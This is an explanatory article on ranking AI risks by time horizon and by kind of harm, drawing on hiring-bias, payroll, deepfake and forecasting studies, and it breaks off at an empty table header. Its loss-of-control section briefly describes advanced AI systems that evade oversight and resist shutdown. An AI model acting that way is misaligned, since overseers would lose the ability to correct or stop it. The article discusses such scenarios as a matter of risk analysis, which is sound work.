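# Sorting AI risks into immediate, near-term and long-term tiers, and the danger of slowing useful innovation

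## What it means to sort AI risks into tiers

Artificial intelligence already causes some harms, and many researchers expect it to cause others later. Governments, companies and research groups sort these risks into tiers so that each tier can have its own priority or rules. Some sort by time, separating harm that is happening now from harm that may come in ten years. Others sort by the kind of harm, by a score for likelihood and severity, or by categories in a statute. A risk's tier often determines how soon it gets funding and regulation, and a rule that comes too early can hold back useful products along with harmful ones.

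### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is anything that can cause damage, such as a leaking gas pipe or a program that ranks job applicants badly. Harm is the damage, whether to a person, a group, property or an institution such as an election. Risk is the possibility that a hazard will lead to harm, and it has two parts, likelihood and severity. Likelihood is how probable the harm is. Severity is how bad it would be, which depends on how many people it reaches, how much each person loses and whether anyone can repair the loss.

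The likelihood of a harm means little without a time horizon, the period in which the harm might occur. Suppose a failure has a 2 percent chance of happening in any one year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one failure in ten years is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. Two forecasters who agree about the failure can therefore give different figures, 2 percent and 18 percent, if one means a single year and the other means ten.

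The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a research review supported by more than 30 countries and international organisations, covers both present and future harm from general-purpose AI. These are models that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the report as stating that these systems are "already causing real-world harm" and may pose further risks that have not yet materialised. Strictly speaking, it is the harms that have not materialised, since a risk exists as soon as the harm is possible.

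### Four cases

Four cases cover most of the range of AI risks: a biased hiring tool, the loss of entry-level programming jobs, AI-made campaign deepfakes, and the loss of human control over advanced AI.

The hiring tool is an ethical risk because the harm is unfair treatment. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The paper applies the American "four-fifths" test, which a position fails when the software recommends one group at less than 80 percent of the rate of the most-recommended group and the gap is statistically significant. Of the applications from Black applicants, 25.87 percent went to positions that failed the test for Black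 applicants.

The same records look harmless when all positions are pooled. The software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar pooled results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. But US guidelines define discrimination job by job, so the position-level figure is the relevant one. The result is based only on the roughly 40 percent of applicants who stated their race.

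The loss of entry-level programming jobs is a socio-economic risk. The best current evidence covers a wider group, all young workers in jobs where AI can do many of the tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the most AI-exposed occupations and grew about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

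The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which draws on the same payroll source, shows large declines among software developers aged 22 to 25 and growth among those over about 35. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, used a national household survey and found that overall US coder employment was still growing, though its annual growth was about 3 percent lower than before ChatGPT. The documented loss is therefore among the youngest developers, and how much of it is due to AI is uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the diverging trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records do.

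A campaign deepfake is an AI-made video, image or recording in which a politician appears to say or do something they never said or did. The risk is political because it damages voters' ability to judge the candidates. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts placed false information among the five most severe harms they expect from AI over the next five years. The other four were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power. This ranking is weaker evidence than hiring records or payrolls, because it is a judgement about the future and because false information is a much broader category than campaign deepfakes.

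Loss of control means that advanced AI systems operate outside anyone's control. At worst, it is an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the review, such scenarios could arise if systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. Experts differ widely on how likely these scenarios are, and past cases can't settle the disagreement because human extinction has never happened.

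### Why anyone sorts

Nobody can work on every AI risk at once. A legislature passes a limited number of bills in a session, and a regulator has a fixed staff and limited legal powers. An agency that enforces discrimination law, for example, can investigate a hiring tool but has no say over how a laboratory trains its next model.

Sorting AI risks into tiers helps people decide deliberately where to use limited resources, instead of following habit or headlines. MIT Sloan quotes Slattery, a researcher on one such ranking, as saying that it gives leaders "the things that experts think are worth paying attention to now," though it does not predict the future with certainty.

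A ranking can also help identify who should act. The experts in the MIT study judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and assigned primary responsibility to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. That seems right for the hiring tool. The vendor, the employer and the regulator need to know that the risk is a high priority. Telling applicants does little good, because they usually cannot inspect or correct the model that rejected them.

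### The three-row scheme

The simplest scheme sorts risks by time alone. Immediate risks involve harm that is already occurring, near-term risks involve harm expected within a few years, and long-term risks involve harm expected later. Each tier usually comes with a different task for government.

| Tier | When the harm comes | Government's usual job | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Already occurring | Enforce: apply existing law, stop the practice, compensate victims | Biased hiring tool; campaign deepfakes |
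| Near-term | Within a few years | Prepare: track early signs, plan support for workers, draft rules | Loss of entry-level programming jobs |
| Long-term | Later | Research: fund studies, develop tests, improve forecasts | Loss of human control over advanced AI |

Enforcement is the easiest job to picture, because there are victims and usually a law. It doesn't require a forecast of where AI is going. In June 2026 a US federal judge refused to dismiss claims that Workday's hiring software discriminates (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The age-discrimination action covers 15,000 people. In November Workday asked the court to split it into individual suits, and a hearing is due on March 9, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). No court has yet decided whether the software is biased. Mills also describes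 a Connecticut law, in effect since October 1, 2026, that bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

Preparation needs at least an early signal, which is why the Stanford lab updates its employment figures every month. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the summary published with the August revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they do not know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilise or reverse. A government facing that uncertainty can plan retraining programmes and decide in advance which numbers would justify launching them, but it would have trouble defending a permanent rule.

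Research is the usual response to the risk of losing control of AI, because experts disagree about how likely that is and a legislator would struggle to say exactly what a rule should forbid. But pairing long-term risks with research is only a convention. If a danger is ten years away and the safeguard takes eight years to build, work on the safeguard has to start within two years.

Other versions of the scheme differ somewhat from the table. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), includes one from Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. She puts privacy breaches, misinformation and cyberattacks in the short term, effects on jobs and the erosion of expertise in the medium term, and climate impacts and a potential loss of human agency in the long term. By August 2026 the payroll data already showed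 a gap for young workers, so "medium term" looks too late for at least some of the effects on jobs.

In *How can we deal with AI risks?*, Kurbalija links when risks arise to how well they are understood, calling short-term risks "known knowns", mid-term risks "known unknowns" and long-term risks "unknown unknowns". Kurbalija also thinks distant risks get too much attention, which is one side of a continuing dispute between researchers of present and future risks. The labels assume that nearer risks are better understood, but the jobs case does not fit this assumption. The decline already appears in monthly data, yet economists still cannot say how much of it AI caused. Even the hiring tool fits the labels badly. The harm occurred between 2018 and 2022, but the position-by-position results appeared in 2026, so for several years hardly anyone outside the company could have measured this immediate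 harm.

### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who assigns a risk to a tier and acts on that assignment can err by responding too late to a real danger or by restricting something useful because of a danger that does not materialise.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a plain-language account of the pymetrics study, gives the researchers' rough estimate of the harm from acting late on the hiring tool. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-favoured group, 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced. A ban on such tools would have drawbacks too. The average position in the study drew 2,404 applications, far more than a hiring manager can read, so employers would need some other filter. Bommasani and colleagues note that earlier research found discrimination in résumé screening as well. Whether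 a ban would have left applicants better off depends on what replaced the tool, which the study did not test.

Coding assistants pose the same problem with less evidence on either side. If AI is eliminating entry-level jobs, a government that waits for proof may leave several graduating classes unable to start their careers. But Crane and Soto point out that coding assistants could either raise or lower employment. Because an assistant lets each programmer work faster, firms need fewer programmers if demand for software is fixed, but they may hire more if cheaper software brings in many new customers. In that case, a limit on coding assistants meant to protect jobs would reduce them.

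A slow response to deepfakes can let a false recording circulate until the polls close, when it is too late for a correction to help voters much. A broad ban passed in haste could also prohibit satire and honest, low-budget campaign videos. The stakes of acting too late or restricting too much are larger when the risk is loss of control over AI. A late response might leave nobody able to correct the mistake, while a needless halt to advanced AI would delay the medical and scientific advances it might have produced.

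Precaution means restricting an activity before anyone has shown its harm, because waiting for proof could allow too much harm. A premature restriction is a rule that lawmakers adopt before the evidence supports it and that sacrifices more benefit than the harm it prevents. Both conditions have to hold. A light reporting duty that proves unnecessary wastes some staff time but may well have been worth having as insurance. When a rule is proposed, people can argue about whether the evidence is good enough, but they often cannot know whether the lost benefits will outweigh the harm prevented. This is why the same proposal can look like sensible precaution to one expert and premature restriction to another.

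### Other ways to build tiers

People sort AI risks into tiers mainly by time, by kind of harm, by a score that combines likelihood with severity, or by legal category. The European Union, for example, uses legal categories and classes most hiring software as high-risk. Continuity Insights, a trade publication on business continuity, distinguishes AI risks as long- or short-term, high- or low-probability, systemic or localised, and high- or low-impact.

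A risk's rank can change depending on whether risks are sorted by time or by a score that combines likelihood and severity. Sorted by time, the hiring tool belongs in the top row because the harm has already occurred. It might score in the middle, since the harm is very likely and serious for the rejected applicant but far less severe than a catastrophe. Loss of control is in the bottom row when risks are sorted by time. Someone who gives it even a 1 percent chance may score it above everything else because the possible loss is so large, while someone who thinks the chance is close to zero may leave it off the list.

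## Sorting by time: when is a risk immediate, near-term or long-term?

To sort risks by time, an assessor picks a date to count from, sets the cut-offs between tiers, estimates when each harm will arrive, and puts the harm in the tier that covers that date. Every step involves a choice that can move a risk up or down a tier, even though sorting by time looks more objective than scoring severity.

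### Building a time tier

The start date matters because rankings go out of date. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, a yearly ranking of global dangers from the foundation behind the Davos meetings, appeared in January 2026 and uses three periods that end in 2026, 2028 and 2036. The Forum collected the survey answers for the ranking in August and September 2025. By December 2026 those answers were more than a year old, AI systems had become much better at hacking, and about half of the "two-year" period had passed.

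Measuring the tiers from each edition's publication date can also hide forecasting errors. Suppose a 2026 edition puts a danger ten years away, and a 2031 edition does the same. The tier hasn't changed, but the expected date has slipped from 2036 to 2041. Printing the calendar year next to the tier would make the slip obvious.

The cut-offs between tiers are conventions, and sources disagree about them. The World Economic Forum treats 2026 as the immediate term, the period to 2028 as the short-to-medium term and the period to 2036 as the long term. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) uses "medium-term" for effects 5 to 10 years away. A harm expected in 2033 is therefore long-term by the Forum's definition and medium-term by the paper's. MIT's expert ranking covers a single five-year period, so it does not separate a harm expected next month from one expected in 2030.

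Estimating the arrival date is harder, partly because it is unclear whether "arrival" refers to the technology, the first victim, or harm large enough to show up in statistics. The employment gap for young workers opened gradually, so it has no single arrival date. Campaign deepfakes are easier to date because elections are scheduled. For loss of control, forecasters usually estimate when a capability will exist, and someone then has to guess how long afterwards the harm would follow, if at all.

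Even a good estimate of when a harm will arrive is a range, but the last step assigns it to one tier, and the same forecast can support any of the three. For example, a harm might have a 30 percent chance of arriving within two years, a 30 percent chance of arriving between two and ten years from now, and a 40 percent chance of arriving later or never. The most likely single outcome is "later or never", which suggests the bottom tier, but the median falls in the middle tier. A cautious official might still prefer the top tier, because a 30 percent chance within two years is high for something serious.

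### Four meanings of "near-term"

Prunkl and Whittlestone looked at how researchers had defined "near-term" and "long-term" AI issues and concluded that the two terms mix four separate dimensions:

- Capabilities: does the issue come from today's AI systems or from much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: do the effects on society come now or much further into the future?
- Certainty: is the issue well understood or speculative?
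- Extremity: does the concern cover effects of every size, or mainly very large ones?

Each dimension is a spectrum. Only capabilities and impacts relate to time. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat the other two, certainty and extremity, as reasons people have for choosing one problem over another. They closely read a handful of texts, which is enough to show that the confusion exists but not how common it is.

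One of those texts, a 2017 career guide by Miles Brundage, defines near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. Because the first definition is based on current impacts and the second on AI's capabilities, a harm that today's AI will cause in 2045 fits neither.

The four running cases spread out once each dimension has its own column.

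| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Existing software | Immediate rejection; possibly lower pay for decades | High: job-by-job records | Serious for each applicant, limited for society |
| Loss of entry-level programming jobs | Current coding assistants | Under way; could affect whole careers | Medium: clear gap, disputed cause | Possibly large, across an age group |
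| Campaign deepfakes | Current image, voice and video generators | Days or weeks before a vote; a changed result lasts years | Mixed: the fakes exist, their effect on votes is unclear | From one local race to a national election |
| Loss of control | Much more advanced systems | Later, possibly permanent | Low: experts differ widely | Highest, up to extinction |

Loss of control is the only risk at the "long-term" end of every column. None of the other three is "near-term" in every column, and the hiring tool shows why that matters. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. For example, suppose two equally able people get a 3 percent raise with each year of experience, and a screening tool delays one of them by two years. That person then earns about 5.7 percent less than the other in every later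 year for as long as the raises continue, even if no employer ever discriminates again. These figures are invented. The pymetrics records cover applications, not later earnings, so we can't tell from them how large the real effect was.

A government that treats the hiring tool only as an immediate risk would probably switch off the software and do nothing about the pay gap. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the old labels encourage this kind of neglect. They focus most of their own work on the medium- to long-term impacts of near- to medium-term capabilities, because other researchers had given those questions less attention.

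The old labels have some merit because, as Prunkl and Whittlestone accept, the dimensions tend to correlate. Anyone who wants to study the largest possible harms, for example, usually has to tolerate more speculation. "Long-term" is an adequate shorthand for loss of control, but a poor one for most of what governments regulate.

### How AI ranked 8th, 30th and 5th in one report

The *Global Risks Report* ranks 33 risks, including "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which came 8th for 2026, 30th on the two-year view and 5th on the ten-year view. Read as a single series, these rankings would implausibly mean that AI is a leading danger this year, falls almost to the bottom of the list by 2028 and returns near the top by 2036. The methodology appendix explains much of this pattern.

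| Period | Task for respondents | Basis of the rank | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis | Number of votes, from 1,302 people | 8th |
| To 2028 | Rate the severity of each risk from 1 to 7 | Average score, from up to 1,105 people | 30th |
| To 2036 | Rate the severity of each risk from 1 to 7 | Average score, from up to 1,105 people | 5th |

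The 2026 question is about likelihood and allows one answer, while the other two are about severity and let respondents rate every risk. A small, worried minority can therefore move a risk up the likelihood ranking without changing its average severity rating much. If 10 of 100 respondents name risk A as their top choice and rate its severity 7, while the other 90 rate it 2, its average severity is 2.5. If everyone rates risk B 5 but nobody names it as their top choice, A gets ten votes to B's none, even though B's average severity is twice as high.

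Something like this could easily have happened with AI. About 52 people (4 percent) chose it, while about 26 (2 percent) chose the risk in 11th place, unemployment and lack of economic opportunity. AI could have fallen out of the top ten if a couple of dozen people had chosen differently. Its move from 8th to 30th is therefore no evidence that anyone expects AI to become safer between 2026 and 2028.

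AI's move from 30th to 5th is more informative, because the question and the scale stay the same. The World Economic Forum also reports that AI had one of the largest increases in the severity score itself, so AI didn't rise only because other risks fell. But it is unclear what respondents meant by severity "over" ten years. If they were adding up harm across the whole period, which includes the first two years, no risk should score lower over ten years than over two, yet geoeconomic confrontation (tariffs, sanctions and the like) did. Many respondents probably pictured the world in 2036. In that case, a planner can learn little from AI's 5th place about whether the harm starts in 2028 or 2035.

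The Forum's own explanation for the low two-year rank is that respondents may see AI risks as "relatively distant or as a segment of other more current risks". The first reading implies that governments have time, while the second implies that some AI risks are already near the top of the list under other categories.

The report's definitions support the second reading for three of the four running cases. Fabricated content falls under misinformation and disinformation, which ranks 2nd over two years and 4th over ten. Job losses from automation fall under unemployment and lack of economic opportunity (13th and 14th), and discrimination falls under the erosion of human rights (8th and 16th). Only loss of control doesn't obviously fit another category, so a respondent who had already counted the other three might well have given "adverse outcomes of AI" a low two-year score.

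The same report contains a second survey with very different results. Between March and June 2025, the Forum asked over 11,000 business executives in 116 economies which five risks were most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country in the next two years. AI came first in Germany and Kuwait. Both surveys cover two years, but the executives considered only their own country and picked from a list.

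The World Economic Forum arranges its chapters differently again, covering election deepfakes in one with a two-year horizon and AI's effect on labour markets in one with a ten-year horizon. Two years seems right for deepfakes, but ten looks too late for jobs, as Daniela Rus's "medium term" did.

### When the harm arrives and when the work must start

People often assume that work on a harm can wait until the harm is due. Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example from 2016, when the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was not an existential threat, citing survey data in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the best-known argument for the threat, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did not depend on such systems being imminent. Etzioni and Bostrom mostly disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and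 feasible.

The relation between the dates is simple:

latest start = expected arrival − lead time

Lead time is how long it takes to get from a decision to working protection, including any research, lawmaking and hiring. In an invented example, officials expect a wave of deepfakes in September 2028, shortly before the US presidential election. A fact-checking team with contacts at the main platforms takes three months to set up, so they can start as late as June 2028. They also expect a danger of losing control of advanced AI in December 2036. Developing reliable tests would take four years, agreeing on an international standard three more, and building an inspectorate another two. They must therefore start this nine-year process by December 2027, six months before the deadline for starting on deepfakes, even though they expect the danger about eight years later.

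For a harm that has already arrived, the rule gives a date in the past. If a training scheme for young programmers takes three years to produce its first graduates, a government that starts now is too late to prevent the losses already recorded in the payroll data. It can still help later cohorts, because the harm has a separate arrival date for each of them.

Sceptics of long-term work have found a weakness in the rule, which is that some work may be impossible to do early. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has set foot there, he argued, so how could anyone work on the problem productively? If a test for dangerous behaviour can only be developed on systems that don't exist yet, starting early doesn't help with that part of the work. The objection is fair for some of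 the nine years in the example, but much weaker for agreeing on a standard process or training inspectors, which take time whatever the final system looks like. A useful estimate of lead time would separate the tasks that can begin now from those that must wait.

Lead times are also guesses. If the nine-year programme really takes eleven, the latest start was December 2025.

### Whose forecast sets the tier?

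Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalist forecasters with unusually good records. Most of those on the panel qualified by finishing in the top 2 percent of a US government forecasting tournament, according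 to the panel's founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the AI company Anthropic, 91 percent of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half expected it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by then.

Some of the 20-year gap between outside experts and people at a leading lab is probably real disagreement, but the two groups are also predicting different milestones. A Nobel-level discovery is one kind of achievement, and the staff's own work is one group of jobs, while the panel's definition covers every desk occupation and adds a cost limit. AI could make a prize-worthy discovery in 2029 and still be worse at tax law than a good tax lawyer in 2045, in which case both groups would be right.

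The tier a risk falls into can depend on who is asked. In August 2026, Sacher and colleagues asked 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults the same question. Most of the staff expected a Nobel-level discovery to be possible by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the adults. A September repeat with a new sample of adults found 44 percent. The two groups broadly agreed about what AI could already do, so their views of current systems don't explain the gap. If a danger depended on the ability to make such a discovery and the cut-off were 2030, most of the staff would call it near-term and most of the public would not. The staff use the newest systems every day, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also work for a company that benefits when people expect rapid progress.

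The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. On the World Economic Forum's periods, the same milestone is short-to-medium term for the superforecasters, long term for the experts and beyond the end of the scale for the public.

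We can apply the lead-time rule to these forecasts by treating AGI as the danger and nine years as the lead time. Counting back from the median date of 2050 gives a start in 2041. Assuming AGI arrives this century, experts put a 25 percent chance on it arriving by 2039 and 50 percent by 2050. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it arrives this century gives roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. Planning around the median date therefore builds in a high tolerance for lateness, because a government that starts in 2041 accepts about a 40 percent chance of being too late. Starting in 2030 cuts that to about 20 percent. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

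The arrival of AGI may be the wrong marker for a risk tier. The same experts gave, on average, a 35 percent chance that AI's impact on society would be at least comparable to agriculture's by 2040, well above the figure of about 20 percent for AGI by 2039. Many of them apparently expect enormous effects from systems that fall short of AGI, and a tier tied to the AGI date would miss those effects.

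Such forecasts have so far mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. The panel's medians for the longest software task that AI would complete at 80 percent success by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) had earlier found that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks. In a separate study of biological risk, AI crossed a critical threshold in early 2025 that most experts had not expected until 2030. This record is a reason to move the panel's dates somewhat earlier, though doing well on a benchmark falls far short of outperforming professionals in every occupation.

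Trend lines are the main alternative to surveys. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. This is unrelated to the horizons used for risks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original trend. At that rate, even large measurement errors shift dates only modestly. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 percent success, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is about eleven times the bottom, a difference of three and a half doublings, or about 14 months.

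The bigger doubt is whether the trend measures the right thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If task lengths in real work also doubled every four months, they would lag the extrapolations by about 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so 20 months looks like a minimum.

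In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzes data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases, so a trend fitted to the easier range can mislead.

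*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. A danger that depends mainly on coding skill may therefore arrive well before one that depends on judgement, and a single date for "advanced AI" would put both in the same tier.

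Forecasters also change their minds, often in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a set of public forecasts. Only one of the forecasters moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 did. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), using another milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A tier based on late-2025 forecasts probably now places the risk too far in the future.

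## Sorting by kind of harm: ethical, socio-economic, political and existential

Risks can be sorted by kind of harm without predicting when the harm will occur, because the categories depend on who or what would suffer. The sorting is still difficult because one harm often has several victims, and one kind of harm can lead to another.

### The four kinds

An ethical risk is a risk of wronging particular people, for example by treating them unfairly, exposing their private lives or demeaning them. A biased hiring tool is a typical case. Equality bodies, data-protection authorities and courts usually deal with these risks, often because someone has complained or sued.

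A socio-economic risk threatens people's livelihoods, or the way a society shares out income and opportunity. This harm can happen without anyone behaving badly. For example, a firm that hires fewer junior programmers because its AI coding assistants are good may treat every applicant fairly and break no law. The job of managing these risks therefore falls mainly to labour and finance ministries, competition authorities and tax offices.

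Political risks threaten either peace between states or the institutions through which people govern themselves, such as elections and a free press. Electoral commissions, legislatures and constitutional courts handle the domestic risks, while foreign and defence ministries handle the international ones. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, describes a fake recording that circulated two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a party leader seemed to discuss buying votes. Fact-checkers exposed it quickly, but a 48-hour pre-election moratorium slowed the correction. The party came second, and nobody knows whether the recording made a difference. The politician could sue for defamation, but that would not undo any effect on the election.

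An existential risk threatens humanity, including future generations, with extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of its prospects. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats it as a subset of catastrophic risk, which covers harms such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. A disaster that kills five million people is catastrophic, but it isn't existential if humanity recovers. No institution has traditionally been responsible for existential risk. The work is now shared among security agencies, government AI-testing institutes and international talks, which lack the settled powers of, say, a competition authority.

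Authors don't all use these terms the same way. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses "ethical risk" and "social risk" interchangeably for a group that includes misinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses. A call to spend more on "ethical risks" could therefore mean spending more on enforcing discrimination law or on nearly every AI risk short of extinction.

### Kind and time vary separately

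The grid below gives an example of each kind of harm at each time horizon, although people often use "ethical" to mean present harm and "existential" to mean distant harm. The near-term and long-term placements are judgements, and a forecaster who expects faster progress would move some of them to an earlier column.

| Kind | Immediate | Near-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Biased hiring tool | Wrongful refusals as AI takes over more welfare and insurance decisions | Mistreatment of AI systems, if any become able to suffer |
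| Socio-economic | Use of artists' and writers' work without permission or payment | Loss of entry-level programming jobs | Mass unemployment across whole industries |
| Political | Campaign deepfakes | An AI arms race between major powers | A surveillance state that no opposition can remove |
| Existential | Disinformation that weakens the response to a future pandemic | A pathogen that terrorists design with AI's help | Loss of control over advanced AI |

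Immediate existential risk is the hardest cell to fill. No existential catastrophe has happened, so the cell contains a present harm that might contribute to one later. A reader who doesn't count such contributions could leave that cell empty. The other eleven cells would still show that the kind of harm doesn't reliably indicate when it will occur. For example, an official who postponed work on all existential risks would postpone work on engineered pathogens.

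### How a large classification is made

Four kinds may be enough for a parliamentary debate, but a company checking its own product needs a finer list. The largest attempt at one is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks that others have already named. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain how they built it by finding published lists of AI risks, copying out each entry, and sorting the entries.

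The search began in April 2024 and produced 17,288 documents. Software that learned from the researchers' decisions put the most promising documents first in the queue, and the team stopped after screening 7,945. They nearly missed a paper they already knew to be important, which was still several thousand places down the queue. They found it almost immediately after switching to a different model. They also asked experts what was missing, but they can't rule out that they missed other papers. The search yielded 43 suitable frameworks, and recommendations up to December 2025 added another 31, for a total of 74, all in English.

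The team then copied out every category and subcategory of risk in its original wording, which produced 1,725 entries. The number of distinct dangers is much smaller because, as *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out, equivalent risks from different frameworks remain separate entries. If 30 frameworks each list "privacy", the database gains 30 entries. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the database grew from about 770 entries in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025. Most of that growth came from adding more lists, so it does not show that AI became twice as dangerous.

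Slattery and colleagues adapted two existing schemes to sort the entries. For the types of harm, they started with a 2022 list of risks from language models and added categories, such as failures of AI safety and competition between developers, for entries that didn't fit. They repeated this until the categories covered all the relevant entries. The final scheme has seven domains, such as "discrimination and toxicity", divided into 24 subdomains.

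The other scheme sorts entries by cause. It records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment, the point at which end users get the product. A campaign deepfake is coded as human, intentional and post-deployment. The hiring tool is less clear, because the coders follow each author's account. They choose "AI" if the author blames the software's decisions and "human" if the author blames the people who chose its training data. The resulting figures, 42 percent of entries coded "AI" and 38 percent "human", therefore describe how people write about AI risk rather than what causes most of the harm.

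"Timing" in this scheme refers to whether a risk arises before or after an AI system is deployed, not how soon it might occur. A post-deployment risk could occur next week or in 2060, so the 62 percent of entries with that label are not necessarily urgent.

The researchers could place 1,506 entries in a domain and 1,480 in the scheme for causes. Most of the rest were too vague or were not risks, like an entry that read "Governance - Regulation" with no explanation of how regulation would cause harm. One person coded each entry, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would code them the same way. The database also doesn't record how likely or severe the risks are, so experts' ratings of them had to come from separate work.

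None of the seven domains is called "political" or "existential". Political risks fall under malicious use (disinformation and surveillance), misinformation, and socio-economic harm (governance failure and races between states). Existential risks are mainly in AI system safety, though engineered weapons fall under malicious use. Counting the political risks among the 1,725 entries would require defining "political" and going through the entries again.

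### How much a typical list covers

In the version that Slattery and colleagues published in March 2026, the median framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and coverage ranges from 1 to 20. A company that used a typical framework as its only checklist would miss two-thirds of the subdomains.

Low coverage can be deliberate, though, and is not necessarily a flaw. Two frameworks cover only one subdomain each. One covers multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other, and the other covers environmental harm. Subjects that almost all frameworks omit are a larger concern. Multi-agent risks appear in just 7 percent of frameworks, compared with 63 percent for unfair discrimination, even though companies now run AI agents in large teams. The welfare of AI systems appears in 3 percent.

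Another way to build a list is to start with recorded incidents. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes a harm taxonomy with 9 categories and 69 subcategories. It extends the scheme of a database of more than 2,200 incidents from media coverage. Reported incidents keep the list close to experience, but a list based only on them would miss harms that haven't happened yet and harms that go unnoticed for years, as the hiring tool's bias did.

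Two narrower lists show how much a list depends on what its author wants to know. Arda names 12 risks to domestic and international politics. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) covers threats large enough to affect whole societies or economies, following the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk. It draws 13 categories from 86 academic papers, without judging how plausible the risks are.

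| Risk | MIT AI Risk Repository | Arda's political risks | Systemic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
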